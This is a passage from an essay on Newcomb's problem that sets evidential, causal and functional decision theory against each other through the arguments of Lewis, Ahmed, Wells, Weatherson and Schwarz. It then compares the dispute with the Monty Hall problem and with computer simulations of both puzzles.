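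Chalmers's test gives a similar result. If we ban the words "free" and "choice", the parties can still say that the visitor weighed the options, that she would have taken both boxes if she had judged that better, and that someone with information about her had predicted what she would do. If Wittgenstein agreed with all of this and only refused to call it a choice, his disagreement with everyone else would be verbal, and he would still have to work out which boxes to take.

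One-boxers of Fourny's kind and two-boxers can still dispute the sentence "If she had taken both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty," which contains neither of the banned words. This sentence may also be ambiguous, since people imagining a different act sometimes keep the past as it was and sometimes adjust it to explain the act. If you keep the past fixed, the cautious visitor's box would still have been full, but if you suppose that she would have taken both only if she had been a bolder person, it would probably have been empty. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can accept both statements once each is spelled out and still disagree about which one she should have acted on. Ahmed and Neal disagree without using the sentence, because Ahmed grants that the choice has no effect on the box and argues from what the choice indicates.

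## What "rational" is being asked about

If a one-boxer and a two-boxer agree about what would have been in the cautious visitor's box but disagree about what it was rational for her to do, they may be judging different things. People use "rational" to describe acts, people, and the rules people live by.

A teacher never accepts late essays, and because her students know this, nearly all of them hand their work in on time. One evening she finds a late essay under her door. Marking it would take ten minutes and help the student, and nobody else would find out. Her rule is good, and so is the strictness that convinces her students she will enforce it, but it doesn't follow that refusing this essay would do any good.

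In Newcomb's problem, you can judge the act of taking one box or two, your character, or the policy or procedure that produces your choice. Character is whatever inclines you one way or the other, such as caution or boldness. A policy is a general rule that you could write down and other people could follow.

| What you judge | What you ask | Answer about one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the box already filled | Which boxes should I take now? | Disputed: one box under the evidential rule, both under the causal rule |
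| Character | What kind of person is it best to be when the predictor examines me? | A one-boxer |
| Policy or procedure | Which rule leaves the people who follow it with the most money here? | A rule of one-boxing |

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers often argue from the results. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, people who take one box average $799,000 more than people who take both. Everyone can know this before choosing, so one-boxers ask how the choice that leaves people poorer could be rational.

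In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis answers for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. Most of them faced an empty box and could decide only whether to leave with $1,000 or with nothing. "The riches were reserved for the irrational", he writes. He took this reply from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had pointed out that if somebody is very good at predicting irrational behavior and pays well for it, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the money is in the box before they choose.

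Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to show that a two-boxer can have had an opportunity to get the million. He imagines that Jones has two buttons, M and O. Pressing O pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain monitors for a pattern that always appears a few seconds before he decides to press M. If the pattern appears, somebody resets the machine so that pressing either button pays an extra $1,000,000. The pattern never appears, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M and had no opportunity to press M without getting the million.

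As Ahmed says, the argument works only for people who hold that you lose the opportunity to do something when somebody stands ready to prevent it, even if they never have to step in. A two-boxer can reject that view. She can also say that once the pattern has failed to appear, Jones can't press M in the next few seconds, so in the sense in which he could have pressed M, he could also have had a different brain state beforehand. Ahmed anticipates this reply and rejects it, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on when one asks what Jones can do.

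Lewis had a different worry about his own side's reply. He found that one-boxers don't have to accept Gibbard and Harper's point that a predictor could reward people for irrationality, even though the point seems to hold on any view of what rationality is. He imagined that the predictor reverses its policy and announces that it will now fill the box for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational by the *evidential* rule.

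Let x be your probability that the million is there if you take one box, and y your probability that it is there if you take both. The evidential rule favors one box when x is more than y + 0.001, because the visible sum is a thousandth of the hidden one. If x is that high, two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards two-boxers. That makes x close to 0 and y close to 1, which contradicts the assumption that x is higher. If x is less than y + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards one-boxers. Then x should be close to 1 and y close to 0, which is again a contradiction. If x is exactly y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never fills the box. But then x and y are both 0, and the choices aren't tied, because taking both pays $1,000 more.

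So nobody can set up the reversed game, in which people who follow the evidential rule knowingly miss a fortune, as two-boxers do. Once they know that the predictor richly rewards a certain choice, the rule recommends that choice. They can miss a fortune only when they don't know what the predictor rewards. Lewis concluded that the argument from wealth ends in a "standoff", because one-boxers can consistently say that the money proves their case and two-boxers can consistently say that it proves nothing. He was judging only that argument, and he continued to favor taking both boxes.

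### Wells's search for a fair game

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), thinks wealth can be good evidence of rational choice, provided everyone had the same opportunities. His example of unequal opportunity replaces the predictor with an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if your eyes seem blue. Suppose a blue-eyed woman always takes only the opaque box and a green-eyed woman always takes both. The blue-eyed woman gets rich because of her eye color, even though her choice costs her $1,000 each time.

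Wells holds that the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans the brain for some feature that one-boxers tend to have. The comparison isn't exact, because you know the color of your own eyes and so your choice tells you nothing about them. He also grants that the evidential rule recommends both boxes in his version. But the example shows that a choice can be correlated with wealth without causing it.

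He then describes a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and the two rules still lead to different results. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You have to take the box, but you can choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000. Paying doesn't change what is inside. A predictor has forecast whether you will pay and set a light according to this table.

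| What the box contains | Predictor expected you to pay | Predictor expected you to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 check | A coin toss sets the light | Light on |
| $4,000 bill | Light off | A coin toss sets the light |

Before you see the light, both rules recommend taking the box for free. Doing so gains you $1,000 on average, while paying would lose you $2,000 on average.

Now suppose that you see the light on, and that the predictor never errs (Wells's calculation also works for one that is right 99 percent of the time). If you pay, the predictor expected you to, and with that forecast the light can be on only if the box contains the check. You gain $3,000 for certain. If you take the box for free, the light would always be on with a check inside but only half the time with a bill, so the check is twice as likely. Your expected gain is

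2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

The evidential rule therefore recommends paying $3,000 for a box you could take for free. It also recommends paying if the light is off, because paying then has an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box for free has a certain loss of $4,000.

Wells adds that you can avoid seeing the light for a $2,000 fee. Someone who knows she follows the evidential rule can work out that if she looks, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Someone who follows the causal rule looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells invites two-boxers to ask the poorer player, "why ya poor?", since she can't blame the predictor when a coin decided what was in every box.

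Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 percent of the time and you can look inside the opaque box before choosing. A follower of the evidential rule would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This resembles paying to refuse Pollock's free gene test, but the fee in Newcomb's problem doesn't leave one-boxers poorer. If it is below $799,000, they still leave with more on average than two-boxers who looked.

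The player who pays the fee would do better if she could bind herself to both decisions in advance, say by giving written instructions to somebody who would carry them out. Wells agrees, but points out that the player who follows the causal rule can't bind herself either, and doesn't need to.

### Ahmed's answer, and Weatherson's

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed distinguishes four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of the evidential rule do at least as well as followers of the causal rule in each. He also offers his own case, in which both groups have the same opportunities and followers of the causal rule end up worse off.

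The central complaint, as Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is that the two players face different choices when they decide about the fee, because they have different evidence about what will happen next. One expects to pay for the box if she sees the light, while the other expects to take it for free.

This answer is a defense of each of her decisions taken separately. Paying the fee makes sense given what she expects to do later, and paying for the box would make sense, by her rule, once she had seen the light. It is a weaker defense of the rule itself, since she expects to make the costly purchase only because she follows that rule. Wells's game is therefore stronger evidence against having the evidential rule as a procedure in that game than against any single act the rule recommends.

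Weatherson also applies the complaint to the argument from wealth. In Newcomb's problem itself, the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one, because they expect to choose differently. If this difference in expectations makes it unfair to compare people's winnings, one-boxers can't use their own winnings as an argument for one-boxing.

He adds a game in which the players' expectations don't differ. You see how a fair coin landed and say "up" or "down". A demon that can't see the coin, but has predicted your strategy, then guesses how it landed. After heads, every theory recommends "up", which always earns at least 40 points, while "down" earns nothing. The players choose differently after tails. The evidential rule recommends "down" over "up", because "down" earns 44 if the demon expected it, while "up" earns 34 on average if the demon expected that. But anyone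 who says "up" after heads and "down" after tails reveals how the coin landed, so the demon guesses correctly and the player averages 42 points.

On the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory, you should say "up" both times, though other versions agree with the evidential rule here. If you always say "up", the demon learns nothing and has to guess at random. A wrong guess after heads gives the player 400 points, so players who follow Gallow average 127.

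Weatherson doesn't think this result is a win for Gallow. If the 400 points were only 50, the same players would average 39.5 and be poorer than followers of the evidential rule. Yet neither theory's advice would change, since what you can win after heads is irrelevant to what you should say after tails. Comparing winnings shows which theory you would have been best off adopting before the game, and that can change even if what you should do at the point where the theories disagree stays the same. Weatherson concludes that defenders of the evidential rule can't coherently use the argument from wealth, because under their rule you are supposed to judge acts by what will follow from the moment of choice.

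### Burgess's two stages

One can accept that it pays to be a one-boxer and still recommend taking both boxes, as long as the two pieces of advice apply at different times. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem into a stage before the predictor gets the information it will use and a stage after. He recommends committing to one box in the first stage and taking both in the second. Mackie gave similar advice about a seer that reads character.

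Two-boxers can accept the first half because it is ordinary causal reasoning. A commitment made before the prediction helps cause it. So if the predictor detects commitments as reliably as it forecasts choices, the causal rule can assign committing the same expected payoffs that the evidential rule assigned to choosing at the table.

Suppose that before the predictor interviews you, you sign a contract to give $2,000 to charity if you ever take both boxes. When you reach the table, taking the second box would gain you $1,000 but cost you $2,000, so under the causal rule, you should now take only one box. The predictor has seen the contract and has probably filled that box, so a two-boxer should be glad to sign.

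In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls this half of the advice uncontroversial. But he points out that if you bind yourself completely, you no longer decide anything when you reach the boxes and just carry out a plan, much as an automaton would. A rational person could therefore end up taking one box even if it is never rational to decide at the table to take only one.

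A resolution is less useful than a contract, because you can drop it. Anyone who plans to follow both halves of Burgess's advice, resolving now to take one box and then taking both later, is planning to take both, and a good predictor may well foresee this. His advice to take both boxes is for people who have not bound themselves before they choose. In the usual version of the problem, this includes everyone, because you hear about the game only after the predictor has made its forecast.

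Burgess argues that while these people are still deliberating, the evidence their act would provide is only hypothetical, so they should go by the evidence they actually have. Whatever that evidence is, taking both boxes has the better expected outcome. Someone like Ahmed will reply that choosing between two acts is exactly when they should consider what each would indicate if they performed it.

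### Yudkowsky and the envied choice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came to the problem from AI research, rejects the second half of this advice. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2008 blog post, he says that "rational agents should WIN". He would start with the people who end up with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable, instead of first deciding what is reasonable and then asking whether reasonable people end up with money.

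He quotes a passage in which James Joyce defends two-boxing through two characters, Rachel and Irene. Rachel took the $1,000, while Irene refused it and is a millionaire. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel admits she does, since the predictor would then have given her the million. But she is wishing for the options Irene had, and she still thinks Irene should have taken the extra $1,000.

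Yudkowsky replies that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever reasoning leads them there, rather than a fixed type of person, such as people with a certain gene. So Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which was also open to Rachel, and his advice is to "just do the act you envy".

He is right that this makes Newcomb's problem different from Wells's game with blue eyes. You can't argue yourself into having blue eyes, but a good argument could turn you into a one-boxer, which helps only if it happens before the prediction. Rachel would get nothing by copying Irene's act today, because her box is already empty. Irene got rich because she took one box and the predictor had expected her to, and Rachel can no longer change what the predictor expected of her.

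Yudkowsky also describes a version with higher stakes, in which your daughter is dying, the visible box holds a serum with a 20 percent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 percent chance. He expects you would then stop caring about what is reasonable and want to win. But you would have more to lose whichever choice you made. If you left the visible serum behind and the opaque box was empty, you would have no serum at all.

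### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed this outlook into functional decision theory. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes it as asking what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box to anyone in your situation, rather than what would happen if you took one box. Two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor succeeds by working out what your procedure will recommend, a different recommendation would mean both a different forecast and a different choice. The theory therefore favors one-boxing.

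Its advice differs from the evidential rule's when the opaque box is made of glass and you can see the million inside.

| Theory | Opaque box covered | Million visible |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes |
| Functional | One box | One box |

Under the evidential rule, you should take the extra $1,000 once you have seen the money, because your choice no longer gives you evidence about what is in the boxes. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving it, because if the theory recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the other box empty.

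When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were following the evidential rule. Many argued that a commitment to one-boxing makes it likely the million will be there, which is a reason to have a policy of one-boxing. After some discussion, they agreed that this reasoning also supported leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. Counting one-boxers would group these students with Ahmed, who takes one box for a different reason and would take both if he could see inside.

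Schwarz objects that functional decision theory addresses "a different question" from the one about which act to choose. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and rarely blackmails people who won't. You know you will never be in this position again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

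Which theory does better depends on what one counts. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow the causal rule lose $1 and those who follow the functional theory are ruined. But if one also counts how often people get blackmailed, the functional theory may do better. Schwarz says this wider count would suit an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime. He accepts that the engineer's question is sensible, but it is different from the one the person with the blackmailer's letter is asking.

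The engineer's answer also depends on which predictors the agent will meet. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, a game in which a demon fills the opaque box only if it thinks you would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this game, because their choice in it doesn't affect whether the demon fills the opaque box. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000, and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. One of his readers answered that such demons are rare, while people who reward those they judge trustworthy are everywhere. This is a fair point about what an engineer should expect. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, which can give them reason to cooperate under the causal rule too.

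Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that they have changed the question. They say the causal theorist imagines your act changing while the output of your decision procedure stays the same, which is impossible. Schwarz denies that causal theorists do this. He says they imagine your procedure producing one-boxing today without any change to what the box contained yesterday. The functional theorist insists that a different output today would have meant a different prediction yesterday. This requires supposing that a mathematical function gives an answer other than the one it does give, and Schwarz notes that nobody has a good account of what follows from an impossible supposition.

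His objection succeeds against anyone who argues that you should now take one box because a one-boxing procedure makes people rich. Two-boxers have accepted that the procedure makes people rich since at least Lewis. But the objection can't show that Yudkowsky means only to judge procedures, because he also tells Rachel what to do at the table, and she disagrees with him about that.

### Leaving out the word

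The parties can now run Chalmers's test by giving up "rational", along with stand-ins such as "reasonable" and "smart". Lewis and Ahmed, for example, could both accept all of the following:

- People who take one box leave with more money, on average, than people who take both.
- Anyone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the predictor gathers its information can expect to gain by doing so.
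- If you were choosing a temperament for your child, and knew only that the child would one day meet this predictor, you would pick a one-boxing temperament.
- Taking one box is a good sign that the million is there, but does nothing to put it there.
- Whatever the opaque box contains, it and the visible $1,000 together are worth $1,000 more than it is alone.
- Someone who had seen inside the opaque box would gain by taking both.

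For some people, this distinction will end the argument. If you called one-boxing rational because you would want to be the kind of person who one-boxes, and your friend called two-boxing rational because the contents of the boxes are already fixed, you can both be right. Some of Schwarz's students may have been in this position.

Lewis and Ahmed disagree about what to do. Suppose you have only just heard of the game and had no chance to commit yourself. The predictor filled the box yesterday, and you can't see inside it. Lewis takes both boxes, and Ahmed's rule is to take one. They want the same thing and agree about everything on the list. Once James's campers stopped saying "go round", they had nothing left to do differently, but here Lewis takes the $1,000 and Ahmed leaves it.

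Lewis gave each side its own word for "rational". He called acts that do best by the evidential calculation "V-rational" and acts that do best by the causal one "U-rational", and his *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) describes such puzzles as disagreements between two conceptions of rationality. With these terms, everyone can agree that one-boxing is V-rational and two-boxing is U-rational, but you still have to decide which to go by, because you can't take one box and also take both. If the parties can state this remaining disagreement only by asking what one "should" do, it may be a case of what Chalmers calls bedrock.

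Two-boxers have an argument about the act alone. Schwarz imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes, and since you already know this, you don't need to ask her. A one-boxer can answer, as Ahmed answered Pollock, that having the friend's information would change the problem, so the argument gives neither side a premise the other already accepts.

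### A stalemate, or a mistake?

The philosopher Terence Horgan, who had defended one-boxing, came to think that the two sides had reached a stalemate. He had pointed out that whether "if you took one box, you would get a million" is true can depend on whether you hold the past fixed or adjust it to explain the act. Each side could try to justify its reading by saying that people who reason that way do better. But two-boxers would have to judge "better" with the past held fixed, and one-boxers with the past allowed to vary, so both arguments would be circular.

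Adam Bales agrees about the argument from wealth, and argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that it leads only to deadlock. Lewis's reversed game supports him by showing why one-boxers needn't accept the two-boxers' excuse, and Weatherson's coin game supports him by showing that the winnings depend on things irrelevant to the disputed choice.

People can fail to convince each other even when one of them is wrong. Lewis thought the argument about riches ended in a draw, but he still thought two-boxing was right. Schwarz believes two-boxing is clearly correct, though he concedes that neither side of the dispute over functional decision theory can prove its case from neutral premises. Wells goes further and rejects the evidential rule altogether because of his coin game.

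Horgan's view fits the debate over Newcomb's problem alone, where both sides know all the facts and have heard all the replies. It doesn't imply that the two answers are equally good, and it doesn't help the person who still has to choose between one box and two. But a rule for choosing also applies to many other cases, and a defender may give it up if it has a result she can't accept in one of them. Wells tried to find such a case for the evidential rule, and other philosophers have tried to find them for both rules by describing bets that would lose money for anyone who followed the rule in question.

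## The comparison with the Monty Hall problem

Some people hope to settle Newcomb's problem the way mathematicians settled the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. Thousands of readers, including professional mathematicians, insisted on the wrong answer to that puzzle, and calculations and experiments eventually changed most experts' minds. Since so many people were confident and wrong about the Monty Hall problem, one side in the debate over Newcomb's problem may be making a similar mistake.

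In the usual version, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and asks whether you want to switch to door 2. If the host always has to open a door you didn't pick, reveal a goat and offer you the switch, then switching wins two times out of three. It loses only when your first pick was right, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the car is behind one of the doors you didn't pick, the host has to open the other one, and switching gets you the car. Most people mistakenly think switching makes no difference, because two doors are left and the car could be behind either.

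Martin Gardner, who later brought Newcomb's problem to a wide audience, published a version of the Monty Hall problem in 1959, according to Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem*. In February 1975, the statistician Steve Selvin turned it into a game show in a letter to *The American Statistician*, with three boxes, one of which held a set of keys. Several readers told him his answer was wrong. He replied that August, in *On the Mony Hall Problem* (1975, misspelled in the original), that his solution rested on two assumptions: that Monty Hall knows which box holds the keys, and that he chooses at random when he can open either of two boxes without revealing them.

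The puzzle became famous in September 1990, when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant told a reader of *Parade* magazine to switch doors. She received more than 10,000 letters, according to Priceonomics, and Utah State University reports that over 1,000 people with PhDs wrote to dispute her answer. One mathematics professor began his letter "You blew it!" and asked her to confess her error. MathPages' *What's the Deal?* quotes him later admitting to "an intense professional embarrassment".

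### How the answer depends on the host

Suppose that you have picked door 1 and that the car is equally likely to be behind each door. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he can't open that door. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, so let q be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case. There are then two ways for you to see a goat behind door 3:

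- The car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- The car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3, with probability 1/3 × q = q/3.

Switching wins in the first case only, so once you have seen the goat, your chance of winning by switching is

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q).

Selvin's host chooses at random when he has a choice of doors, so q is 1/2 and switching wins with probability 2/3. If the host opens door 3 whenever he is allowed to, q is 1 and switching wins with probability 1/2. If he opens door 3 only when he has to, q is 0 and switching is certain to win. The probability is never below 1/2, so under these rules switching is never worse than staying. Someone who always switches also wins two-thirds of her games whatever q is, because she wins whenever her first pick was wrong. q only affects how her losses divide between the games in which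 the host opens door 2 and those in which he opens door 3.

The answer changes if the host reveals the goat by accident. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) describes a version called the "Monty Fall" problem, in which the host slips on a banana peel and knocks open one of the doors you didn't pick. Suppose you play 600 games and pick door 1 every time.

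| Where the car is | Number of games | Selvin's host opens door 3 | The host who slips opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Door 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 200 | 0 | 100 (revealing the car) |

With Selvin's host, you see a goat behind door 3 in 300 games, and switching wins 200 of them, so your chance of winning by switching is 2/3. With the host who slips, you see a goat there in 200 games, and switching wins 100, so your chance is 1/2, even though you see the same thing in both versions.

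A host can also choose when to offer the switch. MathPages compares him to a man running a shell game who charges a dollar and pays three if you find the pea. If you pick an empty shell, he can turn it over and keep your dollar, so if he instead turns over a different shell and invites you to switch, you have probably found the pea. Similarly, if a host offers the switch only to people who have picked the car, switching always loses.

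More generally, suppose the host offers the switch to a fraction α of the people who picked the car and a fraction β of those who picked a goat. Twice as many people pick a goat, so switching wins with probability

2β/(α + 2β).

The chance of winning by switching is 2/3 if every contestant is offered the switch and 0 if only those who picked the car are. It is 1/2 if the host offers the switch to everyone who picked the car and half of the others. MathPages suggests that a real show might do something like this, because it would be dull if contestants always had an obvious best move.

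The question in *Parade* did not rule out these hosts. It described a host who knew where the car was, opened another door and offered a switch, but nothing in it required him to do this every time. Monty Hall later demonstrated this with a contestant. When she picked a goat, he announced that she had lost, and when she protested that he hadn't offered her a switch, he asked where it said he had to. When she later picked the car, he talked her into switching.

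Vos Savant's critics could still have been wrong about the question they had read. A few people did think about the host's motives, including a woman named Anya, who said she would keep her first door because you never know why Monty is opening another one. But vos Savant reported that only a few of the thousands of letters mentioned any ambiguity. The professor argued that showing one door to be a loser must make the other two equally likely to win, which is a mistake if the host always has to reveal a goat. When he changed his mind, he didn't say he had been imagining a different game.

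The psychologists Krauss and Wang argued in 2003 that most people assume the standard rules even if nobody states them. Their evidence was that most people give the two remaining doors equal chances, which makes no sense if they are imagining a host who offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car. MathPages objects that a host can make the chances equal by offering the switch at the right rates to contestants who picked the car and those who didn't. That is true, but someone who says "there are two doors, so it's fifty-fifty" probably hasn't worked out those rates.

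The wording was therefore incomplete, but many people who answered the question had also made a real mistake about probability. To know what you can infer from an observation, you need to know the protocol, the rule that determined what you would be shown. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, make the same point about several other puzzles, including one that the statistician Glenn Shafer used to argue for putting protocols back into probability theory.

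A friend holds two cards from a deck that contains only the aces and deuces of hearts and spades. If you ask whether she has an ace and she says yes, five of the six possible hands remain, and the chance that she has both aces is 1/5. If you ask instead whether she has the ace of hearts and she says yes, three hands remain, and the chance is 1/3. Suppose you ask only whether she has an ace, and she answers, "Yes, in fact I have the ace of hearts." If she would have picked an ace at random to mention when she had both, the chance is still 1/5. If she would have mentioned the ace of hearts whenever she had it, the chance is 1/3. You need to know how she decides what to volunteer, just as you need to know how the host decides which door to open. The Monty Hall problem therefore has a lesson that applies well beyond game shows, whereas James's puzzle about the squirrel does not.

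### Why people compare the two puzzles

In Newcomb's problem, too, someone else acts before your final choice, following a rule that the story only partly describes. Stalnaker first imagined a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone, much as a reader of the *Parade* question might imagine a host who opens a door by accident. People who suspect a trapdoor are imagining yet another rule. In both puzzles, the stated facts can fit several rules that call for different choices.

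felipec's *Recursive thinking, Newcomb's problem, and free will* argues that two-boxers are caught in a mental trap. A reader of the post writes that there is "no unique solution because there is no unique problem", and thinks this explains the whole dispute. The reader compares Newcomb's problem to a choice between two boxes, one containing either $0 or $10 and the other either $0 or $10,000. Most people would probably take the second, but they can't deduce that this is right without knowing who filled the boxes and why. Someone demonstrating the puzzle in a classroom, for example, would make sure that the $10,000 box was empty.

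Newcomb's problem is not incomplete in the way the Monty Hall problem is, where filling in the host's rule ends the argument. Filling in the predictor's rule ends some arguments about Newcomb's problem, but Neal and Ahmed still disagree about a predictor whose accuracy and method they both understand.

People who make the strongest comparison think Newcomb's problem already has an answer that a calculation or a computer can reveal. A forum post, *Using code for Newcomb's problem*, argues that decades of discussion have failed and that programming should replace it. The poster points out that even the great mathematician Paul Erdős had the wrong intuition about Monty Hall, and credits simulations with showing the true answer.

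The poster's program simulates a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. One-boxers average about $990,000 and two-boxers about $11,000. The poster concludes that anyone who still defends two-boxing must deny basic probability.

The program also picks a one-boxer and a two-boxer at random and measures how often the one-boxer has more money. This happens when the predictor is right about both, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. The poster treats this probability as decisive and concludes that one-boxing is best only when the predictor's accuracy is above about 71 percent, the point where its square passes one half.

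Other forum members objected that the program calculated the wrong thing. One of them reduced the hidden prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and the program still gave 98 percent. With that prize, one-boxers would average about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010, so taking both boxes is better even under the evidential rule. The program correctly calculated how often a random one-boxer would be richer than a random two-boxer, but a player isn't trying to end up richer than another player. With the usual prizes and an accuracy of 0.7, the one-boxer is richer only 49 percent of the time, yet one-boxers average $700,000 and two-boxers $301,000.

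The poster chose the wrong number to compute and could correct the mistake by comparing the averages. But the same objection applies to the averages, because the two sides also disagree about which ones to compare.

### Two simulations with the same predictor

Suppose a program has 1,000 visitors, 500 inclined to take one box and 500 inclined to take both. The predictor reads the inclination of 90 percent of each group correctly, and it puts the million in a visitor's box if it expects that visitor to take only one. It therefore fills the boxes of 450 visitors inclined to take one box and 50 inclined to take both, 500 in all.

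You can finish the program in two ways. In the inclination simulation, each visitor follows their inclination. In the coin simulation, somebody tosses a fair coin for each visitor after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the coin decides whether that visitor takes one box or both. Neither the visitors nor the predictor knows about the coin beforehand, so Nozick's rule about people who choose at random doesn't apply.

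| Simulation | One-boxers with a full box | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers with a full box | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | 450 of 500 | $900,000 | 50 of 500 | $101,000 |
| Coin | 250 of 500 | $500,000 | 250 of 500 | $501,000 |

(The coin simulation would give slightly different figures each time, but these are the averages over many runs.)

One-boxers did $799,000 better than two-boxers in the inclination simulation and $1,000 worse in the coin simulation, although the predictor was equally good at reading people in both. In the inclination simulation, the predictor had filled the boxes of most people who took one box. In the coin simulation, a coin toss decided who took one box, so one-boxers were no more likely than anyone else to have a full box.

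A one-boxer can object that the coin simulation isn't Newcomb's problem. The predictor reads inclinations with 90 percent accuracy, but its forecasts match what the visitors do only half the time. A programmer ran into this difficulty in *Newcomb's paradox simulation*, an online discussion. The programmer had written a simulation that favored taking one box and worried that the code had the answer built in. But separating the prediction from the choice made the predictor inaccurate, which violated the conditions of the problem. One reply was that no simulation can support taking both boxes while meeting those conditions.

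That reply is right if the program may only compare what one-boxers and two-boxers actually receive. But you can add an instruction to the inclination simulation, with its predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, to calculate what each visitor would have received from the same two boxes by making the other choice. Every one-boxer would have received $1,000 more, and every two-boxer $1,000 less. The simulation still meets all the conditions, and it produces the $1,000 difference on which two-boxers base their argument.

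Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might write the extra instruction differently. To find out what a one-boxer would have received by taking both boxes, the program could change her inclination and run the predictor again, which would lower her average from $900,000 to $101,000. The programmer has to decide whether "if she had taken both" means that the box stays as it was or that the predictor makes a new forecast. Running the program can't help, because a computer will carry out either instruction.

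Medical researchers use coin tosses, or their equivalent, to decide who gets a drug, so that they can find out what it does. If patients choose for themselves, those who take the drug may be healthier to begin with, so their better results may not be due to the drug. The coin simulation similarly shows that taking the second box adds $1,000, which Ahmed already accepts. But he thinks you should act on what your choice indicates, and a coin isn't making your choice. A two-boxer can reply that she knows this and still wants to know what her act would add. Two people can run both simulations, agree on every result, and still disagree about which one to follow.

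Writing the code is still useful. *Basic simulations*, a chapter in an online textbook, points out that people who turn a theory into a program often notice unstated premises. For example, the programmer who worried about building in the answer had noticed one.

### Writing "prediction equals choice" into the program

Di Lavore and colleagues designed a small formal language for puzzles like these because they believe that "proper formalisation dispels confusion". A program in their language picks values at random and uses an OBSERVE statement to delete every combination of values that doesn't fit the observation. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

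Their Monty Hall program puts the car behind a random door and applies the host's rule. You have picked the middle door and seen him open the left one, so the program deletes the cases in which he opens the right one. The car is behind the right door in two-thirds of the remaining cases. For the host who slips, the program deletes only the cases in which the car is behind the left door, and the other two doors are equally likely. The language works well here because you have to write down the host's rule.

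In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible prize is $1 and the hidden one $10. The program picks a prediction and a choice at random, which gives four equally likely combinations. It then runs OBSERVE(prediction = choice), which deletes the two combinations in which the predictor is wrong. One-boxing now pays $10 and two-boxing $1. When they change the program so that the predictor is right only 80 percent of the time, one-boxing pays $8 on average and two-boxing $3. They conclude that one-boxing gives the better outcome in both versions.

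Without the OBSERVE(prediction = choice) statement, two-boxing wins, with an average of $6 against $5 for one-boxing, so the statement determines which choice comes out ahead. It does express part of the story, that the predictor is supposed to be right. But when the contestant in the Monty Hall problem sees the host open the left door, she has observed that he didn't open the right one. Someone standing in front of the two boxes has not observed that the prediction matches her choice, since she hasn't chosen yet and can't see the prediction.

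To compare the two acts, the program next "observes" first that she takes both boxes and then that she takes only one, and works out the average payoff in each case. This treats her act as news about what is in the box, as the evidential rule does, so the program favors one-boxing. The language itself is neutral, because a two-boxer could use it to write the coin simulation, which favors two-boxing. That program picks an inclination, bases the prediction on it, and then picks the choice separately.

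The University of Toronto's *Newcomb's paradox*, a programming exercise with a worked solution, uses a similar method. In its program, the predictor guesses at random, because the player doesn't know how the prediction is made, and then the player chooses. The program also requires the prediction to match the choice with a given probability. This produces the evidential calculation again, with the same threshold of 0.5005. A two-boxer would accept the arithmetic.

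### Where the comparison fails

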